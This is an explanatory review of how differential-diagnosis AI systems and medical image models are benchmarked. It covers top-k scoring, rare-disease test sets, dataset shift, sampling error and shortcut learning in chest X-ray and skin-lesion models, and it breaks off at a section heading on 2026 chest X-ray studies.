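# Testing differential-diagnosis AI on respiratory, skin and rare diseases, and the limits of single-dataset results

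## What differential-diagnosis systems do and how they are scored

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. The term also refers to the process of narrowing that list. Doctors need a list because symptoms rarely point to one disease. Chest pain, for example, can come from the heart, a lung or the esophagus. The doctor starts with the complaint, asks about other symptoms and past illnesses, and revises a short list of possible diseases with each answer. Examinations and laboratory tests then rule out most of them. According to *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, the list also guides the choice of tests and helps doctors catch serious conditions that are easy to miss.

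Programs that produce ranked lists of possible diagnoses have existed for decades. Researchers test them on patients whose disease doctors have already established, and check how high on the list that disease appears. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, which depends on many decisions they made.

### One patient, from complaint to list

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of roughly 1.3 million computer-generated patients and prints a few of their records in full. One is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain that came on fast, feels like a knife stroke, and is present even at rest. She feels it in her upper chest and both breasts and rates it 7 out of 10. Exertion makes her symptoms worse and rest eases them. These symptoms suggest a heart problem, but her history complicates the diagnosis. She smokes and has chronic obstructive pulmonary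 disease, and both she and some of her relatives have had a collapsed lung.

A commercial program, which a telemedicine company had already used with real patients, turned these facts into a list with probabilities:

1. Unstable angina, 0.262
2. Stable angina, 0.201
3. Possible heart attack, 0.160
4. Acid reflux, 0.145
5. Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), 0.091
6. Atrial fibrillation, 0.082
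7. Spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung without injury), 0.060

Her actual disease is last on the list. The doctor who commented on the case called it atypical for her age and sex, rare but possible, and stressed that anyone taking her history should ask thoroughly about the heart. The list is reasonable because it contains the right answer and starts with conditions nobody wants to miss, but it would still fail on most of the scores described below.

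### What kinds of program make these lists

The program behind that list is rule-based. Its makers compiled more than 20,000 medical papers into a knowledge base that records how common each disease is and how strongly each symptom or risk factor counts towards it. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, is a similar program. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, report that its knowledge base contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings. Users cannot paste in a doctor's note and have to look up each finding in the program's own dictionary. A blood result, for instance, goes in only as "high" or "normal", without the figure. But users can click on any disease in the list to see which findings support it.

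Phenotype-matching tools serve mostly people with rare genetic diseases. (In Europe, a disease is rare if it affects no more than about 1 person in 2,000.) A phenotype here is an observable abnormality, and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is the standard vocabulary for phenotypes. Each term names one abnormality, such as atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart (OBO Foundry, *Human Phenotype Ontology*). The terms form a hierarchy, so a specific defect also counts as a case of the broader one above it. Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2023) report in *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* that the HPO's curators have attached these terms to more than 8,100 rare diseases. A tool can therefore compare a patient's phenotypes with those listed for each disease and rank the diseases by fit.

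Exomiser is the best-known tool of this type. It takes HPO terms, with or without the patient's genetic sequence, and returns a ranked list of disease codes. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) ran it on HPO terms alone to compare it with language models, and Exomiser was more accurate (*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not need a dictionary. Feldman and colleagues gave theirs the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses, ranked from most to least likely. But the same text can produce a different list the next time, and because the answers are free text, someone must decide whether a name on the list means the same disease as the recorded diagnosis.

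Agent systems use a language model as part of a larger procedure. In an example from *MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025), the patient is a 9-year-old girl who is short of breath. A model acting as the doctor asks a simulated patient about her symptoms, which began a few days ago, are getting worse and include a whooping cough. The system then searches PubMed, an index of medical papers, and retrieves similar solved cases, including a four-year-old with croup. Its first list ranks whooping cough first and croup second. The use of "whooping cough" for both a symptom and a disease probably contributed to this error. After further rounds, the system ranks croup, the correct diagnosis, first. Newer systems divide the work further. *HeartAgent* (2026), built for cardiology, uses one agent to propose diagnoses, one to look for explanations outside the heart, one to review the proposals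 and add to them, and one to find references.

### The choices behind every test

The woman with chest pain was a full-profile case, in which the program received all her symptoms and history at once. In an interactive test, the system typically starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and must ask for the rest. Rose and colleagues allow at most 15 questions because studies of real consultations suggest that physicians usually ask fewer than that.

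Interactive tests are closer to practice, but another language model usually answers the system's questions. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such simulator, which holds the patient's file and reports a test result when the system under test requests it. If the file contains no such result, the simulator is instructed to write a realistic one that is consistent with the case. In one variant the file also includes the final diagnosis, so a made-up result could easily be biased towards it. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), an interactive test in brain and nerve imaging, demands more of the system. It offers no menu of available scans and requires a revised list of diagnoses with probabilities after every turn, so graders can score the intermediate steps as well as the final diagnosis.

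Test designers also decide whether to give the system a candidate list, a fixed set of diseases it must pick from, or leave the test open-ended. A short list makes it easier to be right by chance. A system that names ten diseases at random from a list of 77 will include the right one 13% of the time, but less than 0.2% of the time if it draws from about 6,000.

RareBench, the rare-disease benchmark of Chen, Mao and colleagues (2024), includes one task with a list of candidate diseases and one without. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 put the right disease first in 46.1% of 527 cases when given 77 candidates, and in 32.3% of 2,185 cases when given none. The candidate list doesn't account for the whole gap, since the 527 cases are mostly common diseases and the 2,185 are all rare. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison.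 It tested GPT-4o with and without a shortlist of rare diseases that a separate model had drawn up for each patient, and the shortlist improved every score.

The form of the case may also affect the score. A vignette is a short case written for teaching, examination or testing, and its writer has already left out most of the irrelevant detail that a hospital record contains. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 75 patients as phenotype lists and as record text. It ranked the right disease first for 39 patients from the lists and 34 from the text, a small difference in the expected direction. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), which draws its 145 rare-disease patients from hospital notes, argues that idealised case studies miss the complexity of real care.

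Where the case description ends also matters. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RareArena, a collection with 49,760 cases cut off before any diagnostic tests and 22,901 that continue up to the final diagnosis. The longer cases should be much easier, because a genetic test result alone can settle the diagnosis.

Finally, researchers must decide whether a case has one correct answer or several. Each DDXPlus patient has a true disease and a reference list of plausible ones, and in nearly three cases out of ten the true disease is not first on that list. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained one system purely to name the true disease, and it succeeded in 99.2% of about 130,000 test cases. But its lists contained only 22% of the diseases on the reference lists, so whether it looks almost perfect or poor depends on which answer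 it is scored against. However, the reference lists came from the same commercial program that ranked the woman's pneumothorax seventh, so the 22% measures agreement with that program rather than with a panel of doctors.

### Top-k accuracy and average rank

Most studies keep to one correct answer and look at its position. Let *N* be the number of patients and *r* the rank of the correct disease in a given patient's list. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first *k* named:

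top-k accuracy = (number of patients with *r* ≤ *k*) ÷ *N*

Average rank uses the position itself, so lower is better:

average rank = (sum of *r* over all patients) ÷ *N*

Average rank needs a rule for lists that omit the correct disease. Rose and colleagues set the rank *r* to 11 whenever the disease is missing from the top ten.

Here are five invented patients and two invented systems. The numbers are the ranks each system gives to the correct disease.

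| Patient's disease | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 | 1 |
| Croup | 1 | 2 |
| Psoriasis | 1 | 3 |
| Sarcoidosis | 8 | 2 |
| Wilson's disease | missing (11) | missing (11) |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |
| **Top-5 accuracy** | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| **Average rank** | 22/5 = 4.4 | 19/5 = 3.8 |

System A scores higher than System B at *k* = 1 and lower at *k* = 5, and they tie on 80% at *k* = 10. B has the better average rank because A ranked sarcoidosis eighth. But RareBench reports the median rank, the middle value when the ranks are put in order, and A's median is better, at 1 against B's 2. A paper could therefore truthfully present either system as better.

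Which number matters more depends on how the program will be used. B is more helpful if a doctor will consider each of five suggestions, and A is more helpful if a busy clinic will act on the top one. Neither number reflects how dangerous a missed disease is, or whether the other diseases on the list make sense. The case of the woman with the collapsed lung scores 0 at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, scores 1 at *k* = 10, and adds a 7 to the average rank. None of these scores reflects that the program was right to include heart disease among the possibilities.

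Swaps like this occur in real results. Rose and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) on 100 RareBench patients. With instructions to reason step by step, it ranked the right disease first for 47 patients and in the top five for 69. Without those instructions, the figures were 46 and 72. Feldman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 (both as of March 2024) 36 difficult cases without laboratory results. Gemini had the right disease in its top five for 10 cases and GPT-4 for 7, but GPT-4 had it in its top 25 for 15 cases and Gemini for 14. These gaps are one to three patients, so firm conclusions about either model would be unwise.

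### Why rare diseases are hard to test

The European threshold for a rare disease, 1 in 2,000 people (50 per 100,000), is a legal convention. The American threshold is fewer than 200,000 people in the country, which was 86 per 100,000 when Congress adopted it in 1983. Experts in Orphanet, a network of 37 countries, maintain the main catalogue of rare diseases, which gives each disease a code. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, counted 6,147 distinct diseases in it. Other sources give more than 7,000 or more than 10,000, depending on what they count as a separate disease.

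Most of these diseases have very few patients on record. Malherbe and colleagues could estimate how common 3,728 of them are, but for 2,947 of those the only evidence was reports of individual cases or families. The 2,610 diseases with individual case reports have 99,795 recorded patients worldwide, an average of about 38 per disease. The 404 most common rare diseases account for 98% of the estimated rare-disease patients in South Africa.

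If a test set mirrors the actual patient population, a few hundred diseases make up nearly all of it, and it barely tests the thousands of others. Giving each disease equal weight, with ten cases for each of Orphanet's 6,147 diseases, would take more than 61,000 cases, and for many diseases ten usable cases may not exist. Existing test sets fall well short of that coverage. Reese and colleagues had 5,213 cases, a large number for this field, but they covered only 378 diseases. RareBench's open-ended task covers 421. RareArena covers more than 4,000, but with an average of only about a dozen screening cases each.

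Most existing cases have also been published, so they may be in a language model's training data. Feldman and colleagues could avoid this problem only because they had 36 cases that, as far as they could tell, nobody had published.

When Rose and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full profiles of 100 DDXPlus patients, it put the right disease in its top five for 90 of them. The patients were synthetic and had respiratory complaints, and the model had 49 diseases to choose from. It is unclear how much a doctor can conclude from a score on this one dataset about a patient who has a rash that two colleagues could not identify and who has so far mentioned half of her symptoms.

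## Why a score from one dataset may not carry over

GPT-4o's score of 90 out of 100 on DDXPlus estimates how often the model would be right across all the patients that could be generated by the software that produced the 100 test cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which such an estimate is sound: the system must not have learned from the test cases, the cases must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

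Doctors usually see patients from a different population, which these conditions don't cover. Much of the answer to whether the score holds for those patients can be worked out with arithmetic before anyone runs an experiment.

### The mix of diseases

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Each disease counts in proportion to its share of the test cases:

overall accuracy = sum over all diseases of (share of cases with the disease) × (accuracy on that disease)

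Take a system that is right for 90% of patients with common diseases and 30% of patients with rare ones.

| Common cases in the test | Rare cases in the test | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 90 + 0.50 × 30 | 60% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 30 | 33% |

The system is the same in every row. A second system that is right for 70% of patients of either kind would score 70% on all three tests, which is 17 points lower than the first system on the first test but higher on the other two.

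Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, use the term "prior probability shift" for a change in the proportions of the diseases when each disease looks the same as before. This is the easiest difference between datasets to correct. If a paper reports accuracy for each disease, readers can recalculate overall accuracy using the proportions in their own clinic. But reweighting can't make up for groups of patients missing from the dataset. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no reweighting can make representative of the general population. Similarly, results on the 49 diseases in DDXPlus can't be used to calculate accuracy on a disease outside that set.

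### When accuracy on the same disease changes

The other half of the formula, accuracy on each disease, can also differ between datasets, partly because the severity of cases differs. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary pregnancy test. At an antenatal clinic, nearly every woman is either clearly pregnant or there with someone who is, so the test looks excellent. It does worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. Diagnosis systems probably have the same problem with vignettes. A textbook case of measles includes the rash, but a child on the first day of measles has a fever and a runny nose and no rash yet.

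*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in how a disease shows itself a "manifestation shift". Researchers can't correct for it without strong assumptions about what changed.

A model's score can also fall on new data because the new patients are more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 models that predict cardiovascular disease. Their median c-statistic fell from 0.76 on the data used to build them to 0.64 on new data. The c-statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being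 more alike. The new patients came from clinical trials, which tend to admit similar people.

A test set's case mix is the diseases, severities and kinds of patient it contains, and the proportions of each. A large change in case mix can make a tool nearly useless. The Wells score, which doctors use to judge how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in a leg vein, was developed for outpatients. In patients in hospital, it did only slightly better than chance, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

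Clinicians also differ in how they record patient information. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumors. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, and differences between clinicians accounted for a fifth of the variation. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A system that relies on hormonal therapy use would give different answers depending on who took the history. According to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, when new data are less precise than the data used to build a model, the model's accuracy falls and its probabilities become too extreme.

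The recorded diagnosis can also be uncertain. Seven expert radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A program had marked half of the 100 as positive. A system's score on the other 48 X-rays, where the radiologists disagreed, would depend on which radiologist supplied the answers.

### Candidate lists, exclusions and giveaway clues

Answer options make a test easier, but how much easier varies widely between datasets. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,035 cases with and without options. The models were GPT-5-mini, with its reasoning set to minimal, and six open models, so none was among the strongest of 2026. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. The gap was 14.1 points on 174 questions from medical entrance exams and 35.4 points on 100 public dermatology cases, so readers can't estimate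 a model's accuracy without options by subtracting a fixed amount from its multiple-choice score.

The answer options also hid differences between models. On the 100 dermatology cases, Qwen3-4B scored 79% and MedGemma-27B 83% with options, but 25% and 52% without them. GPT-5-mini graded the free-text answers that automatic scoring couldn't settle, and it may have been lenient, because two resident physicians who rechecked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. The real gap between the two formats could therefore be wider than reported.

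Excluding some patients from a dataset makes a test easier in a less obvious way. Entrants in a 2017 contest had to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues point out that the dataset included only smokers with no recent illness such as pneumonia. The winning program may therefore never have had to tell cancer from pneumonia, and its score leaves out the mistakes it would make there. Some exclusions happen before researchers get involved, because local referral habits affect which patients reach a hospital (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). Tests of diagnostic accuracy also leave out the patients who most need help, those whom nobody could diagnose. This is difficult to avoid because researchers need a known answer to score against.

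A dataset can also contain clues that have little to do with the disease. Van Calster and colleagues report on a program that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When its testers compared patients with a fracture only to patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the figure dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52. The program had mostly learned which patients tend to break a hip and how the hospital handles them. Chest X-ray and skin-image models have shown similar weaknesses at new hospitals. Written cases can include wording that reveals the answer (diagnosis leakage), and the test cases or their source reports can be in a model's training data (contamination). All of these raise the score on one dataset but don't help with a new patient.

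Data changes over time even within a single hospital system. Researchers checked EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk did not get systematically worse, with a c-statistic between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. A ranked list may therefore stay useful after its probabilities have become misleading.

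### Sampling error

Collecting more cases from the same source doesn't remove any of these differences, but it does reduce sampling error, the part of a score that is due to which cases happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a system with accuracy *p* on *n* independent cases:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 cases and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. GPT-4o's score of 90 out of 100 has an interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The system that named the true disease for 99.2% of about 130,000 DDXPlus cases has an interval that extends only about 0.05 percentage points either way, but that precision applies only to DDXPlus patients.

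The formula underestimates the standard error when cases come in groups. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. Rare-disease collections probably have the same problem, since several patients may come from one family or one published series.

Results for individual diseases are much less reliable. If a test has 100 cases of 100 different diseases, the result for each disease is either 0% or 100%. A system with an even chance on every disease would score about 50% overall, and so would a system that always recognizes 50 of the diseases and never recognizes the other 50, so the test can't show which kind of system it is. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for external validation, which means testing a finished system on data from a source that played no part in building it.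 The rule is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest outcome group. If it applied to each disease, Reese and colleagues would have needed at least 100 cases for each of their 378 diseases, or 37,800 in total, about seven times as many as they had.

Comparing two systems takes a separate calculation. Suppose A is right on 50 of 100 cases and B on 58 of the same cases. If a reader has only each system's confidence interval, the 8-point difference has a margin of about 14 points and could easily be chance. If the systems disagreed on only 12 cases and B was right on 10 of them, the margin falls to under 7 points and B is probably better. If they disagreed on 40 cases and B was right on 24, the margin is about 12 points. Readers can only make this calculation if the paper publishes results for each case. Language models' scores also vary from run to run, sometimes by more than the reported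 gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026).

### Choosing a method on the test data

Researchers usually try several prompts, models or settings and report the best result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this inflates the result because the highest score tends to go to a prompt that did well on these particular cases by chance. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors on the same 100 cases, the best would score about 58% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the prompts would tend to miss the same cases.

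Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a model's settings are chosen on the test data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and compared settings chosen on the test data with settings chosen on separate data. Choosing on the test data raised the scores on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the order of the models barely changed. However, their data pools had between 2,767 and 60,000 examples, and chance affects scores more in a test of 100 patients.

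In earlier work, researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. Most of the drop came from small differences in the new images, with little due to overfitting to the old test set. This suggests that the bigger risk is fitting a method to the particular characteristics of one dataset, which holding back some of the data does not prevent.

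*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes a prompting method for GPT-4 that was developed on medical exam questions, with 20% of each dataset kept hidden until the end. The method did marginally better on the hidden questions, so luck had not inflated the score. But those questions came from the same exams, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on patients on a ward. Systems such as MEDDxAgent, which look up solved cases for each patient, carry a similar risk. If the cases come from the same source as the test, they also teach the model that source's style and usual diagnoses, and retrieving them may not help on another dataset.

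### What a test of rare-disease patients leaves out

RareBench's open-ended task and MIMIC-RD contain only patients with rare diseases. A system that listed only rare diseases for every patient would lose no points for doing so, but it would cause problems in a clinic.

Suppose a clinic runs a system on 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a rare disease. The system raises an alert for 60% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and, by mistake, for 5% of the patients without it.

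| | Rare disease | No rare disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 alerts are right, or about 11%. A test set of only rare-disease patients covers just the first column, so it would show the 60% but not the 495 false alarms. An 11% rate may be good enough if an alert leads a doctor to spend two minutes reconsidering the case, and much too low if every alert leads to genetic sequencing. For one disease right at the European threshold of 1 in 2,000, the same system would find 3 of 5 patients and raise about 500 false alarms.

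The false-alarm rate also depends on who the unaffected patients are. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have one. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, and the test is right for 97% of each group. A positive result would then mean a 78% chance of infection. In a second study, of the general population, the test detects 72% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 92% of uninfected people, so the chance falls to 50%. The first study overstated the test's accuracy because infected patients are easy to tell from orthopedic patients. A rare-disease alert therefore needs testing on patients whose common illnesses look like rare ones.

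### What one dataset can support

Machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on shared datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defense research agency, wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress. It began publishing data for specific problems and scoring every team on held-out cases.

Existing datasets have considerable practical advantages. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and check the result, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. All systems receive the same cases, and researchers can change one thing at a time, as Fang and colleagues did with the answer options. Collecting data from new patients is slow and expensive, while existing data are convenient and often cheaper, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer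 and colleagues, 2024). Generated datasets can also be very large. DDXPlus averages more than 2,600 test cases per disease, which would be hard to match with real patients.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a sound benchmark can show, without further evidence, how often a system would err on new cases from the same source, which of several systems does better on them, and whether a design choice reduces errors there. So GPT-4o's result supports the claim that, with 49 diseases to choose from, it would put the right one in its top five for between 84% and 96% of DDXPlus patients. Failures may be more informative than successes, because a system that can't recognize croup in a clean, complete vignette is unlikely to recognize it in a hurried note.

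Rankings carry over better than scores, at least for older image models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models that did better on ImageNet, a large image collection, also did better on many other image datasets, although their accuracy figures did not replicate. Rankings of language models are less consistent. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, two of them medical. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about three in four pairs of models in the same order. After each model had the same extra training for each benchmark, tau rose to 0.76, or nearly nine pairs in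 ten. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each model's earlier training prepared it for a given test. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Even a second dataset gives limited evidence, because one external validation is "only a snapshot" of a single place and time, according to Van Calster and colleagues. Riley and colleagues note that a new dataset from a similar population shows only that the result is reproducible. Testing whether it transfers requires patients who differ in ways that matter for the intended use. Dockès and colleagues recommend scoring each site separately and looking at the worst one, because a pooled average can hide a failure. They also warn that independently collected datasets may share a bias, for instance if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere. With rare diseases,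 the likely shared bias comes from publication, since many cases are available because a doctor found them interesting enough to write up.

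## Chest X-ray and skin-image models tested at other hospitals

Some of the clearest evidence on how trained diagnostic systems perform at new hospitals comes from models that read images. A typical image model scores each patient for one disease or a handful of findings, which is a narrower task than producing a ranked list of diagnoses. Researchers usually measure its performance with the c-statistic, which imaging papers call AUC or AUROC. A fall in the c-statistic can't be converted into a fall in top-k accuracy, and typed cases have no scanner settings, so these studies can't predict how far a language model's score would drop. They do help explain why scores drop, because the researchers also identified the clues the models relied on. Text cases may contain similar clues, such as a hospital's note template or a journal's house style.

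### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's c-statistic on images not used in training.

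| Trained on | Tested at NIH (22,062 images) | Tested at Mount Sinai (8,388) | Tested in Indiana (3,807) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays each did worse on the other hospital's, with AUC falling by 0.055 and 0.085. Neither did significantly worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

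The network trained on both hospitals had a c-statistic of 0.931 when the researchers pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, far above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. The c-statistic measures how often a network scores a patient with the disease above a patient without it. At those rates, nearly three out of four such pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can get all of those pairs right by scoring Mount Sinai images higher, without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave a c-statistic of 0.861.

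A separate network correctly identified 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH images as coming from NIH, and most small patches of an image were enough to identify the source. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Even within one hospital, Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient images from emergency department images without error. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

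To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the network's score rose on patients from the two training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

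Benchmarks that pool text cases from several sources could have the same weakness. If all the respiratory cases follow one format and all the skin cases another, a model can narrow the list of diseases from the format alone.

### COVID-19 detectors and image markings

Early in the pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources also distinguished the two diagnoses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way to see what a model trained on it would learn. It combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. They also used a second dataset, meant to be fairer, in which all 1,596 positive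 and 96,270 negative images came from one region of Spain.

The networks were nearly perfect on new images from their own dataset and much worse on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the c-statistic fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for one network and from 0.992 to 0.76 for the other. The drop occurred even when both groups came from the same region. The researchers also tested whether the drop could instead be explained by images chosen for publication showing more obvious disease than those of patients who merely had a positive laboratory test. They relabeled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs counted as positive, and the drop remained.

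To find which clues the network used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left/right markers, printed arrows and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the markers between one infected and one uninfected patient's images, the network's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only a handful raised the estimate by more. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, also raised the estimate.

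Testing at a second hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Networks can recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, equally well at different hospitals. If either is linked to infection at every hospital, a model can use it to predict infection and still pass an external validation.

Better data collection helps reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect specific shortcuts, which found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. Still, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

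### Skin cancer and under-represented skin tones

Dermatology datasets usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set from 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The biopsies showed whether each lesion was cancer. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed in the same three-year period, so differences in disease explain little of any gap in AI performance between the two groups.

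They tested three existing models on whether a lesion was malignant or benign, again measured by the c-statistic.

| Model | Original test data | All of DDI (656) | DDI, common diseases only | DDI, light skin (208) | DDI, dark skin (207) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

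All three skin-image models did worse on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin, where its c-statistic was no better than chance.

But skin tone can't account for most of the overall drop, because the models also did far worse on DDI's light-skin images than on their original data. Uncommon diseases explain part of it, since scores rose when the researchers removed them. Another likely cause is that DDI's benign lesions are mostly ones that looked suspicious, because doctors rarely biopsy a harmless-looking mole. The HAM 10000 model had also learned only from dermoscopy images, which are taken through a magnifying device, while DDI's photographs mostly came from smartphones.

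Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000, the two models whose internal settings they could access, further on DDI images. DeepDerm then scored 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000 scored 0.74 and 0.77. This suggests that the gap came from missing training data rather than from dark skin being inherently harder to classify. However, the extra training images came from the same clinics as the test images, so the improvement may not carry over to another hospital.

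The diagnostic labels in a dataset can also be biased. Three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs by majority vote, without the biopsy results, and caught 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Many skin datasets use such judgments as labels, so models trained on them learn the dermatologists' errors.

### Chest X-ray models in 2026

The drop has not shrunk consistently since 2018. Two studies from 2026 used broadly similar methods and got very different results.

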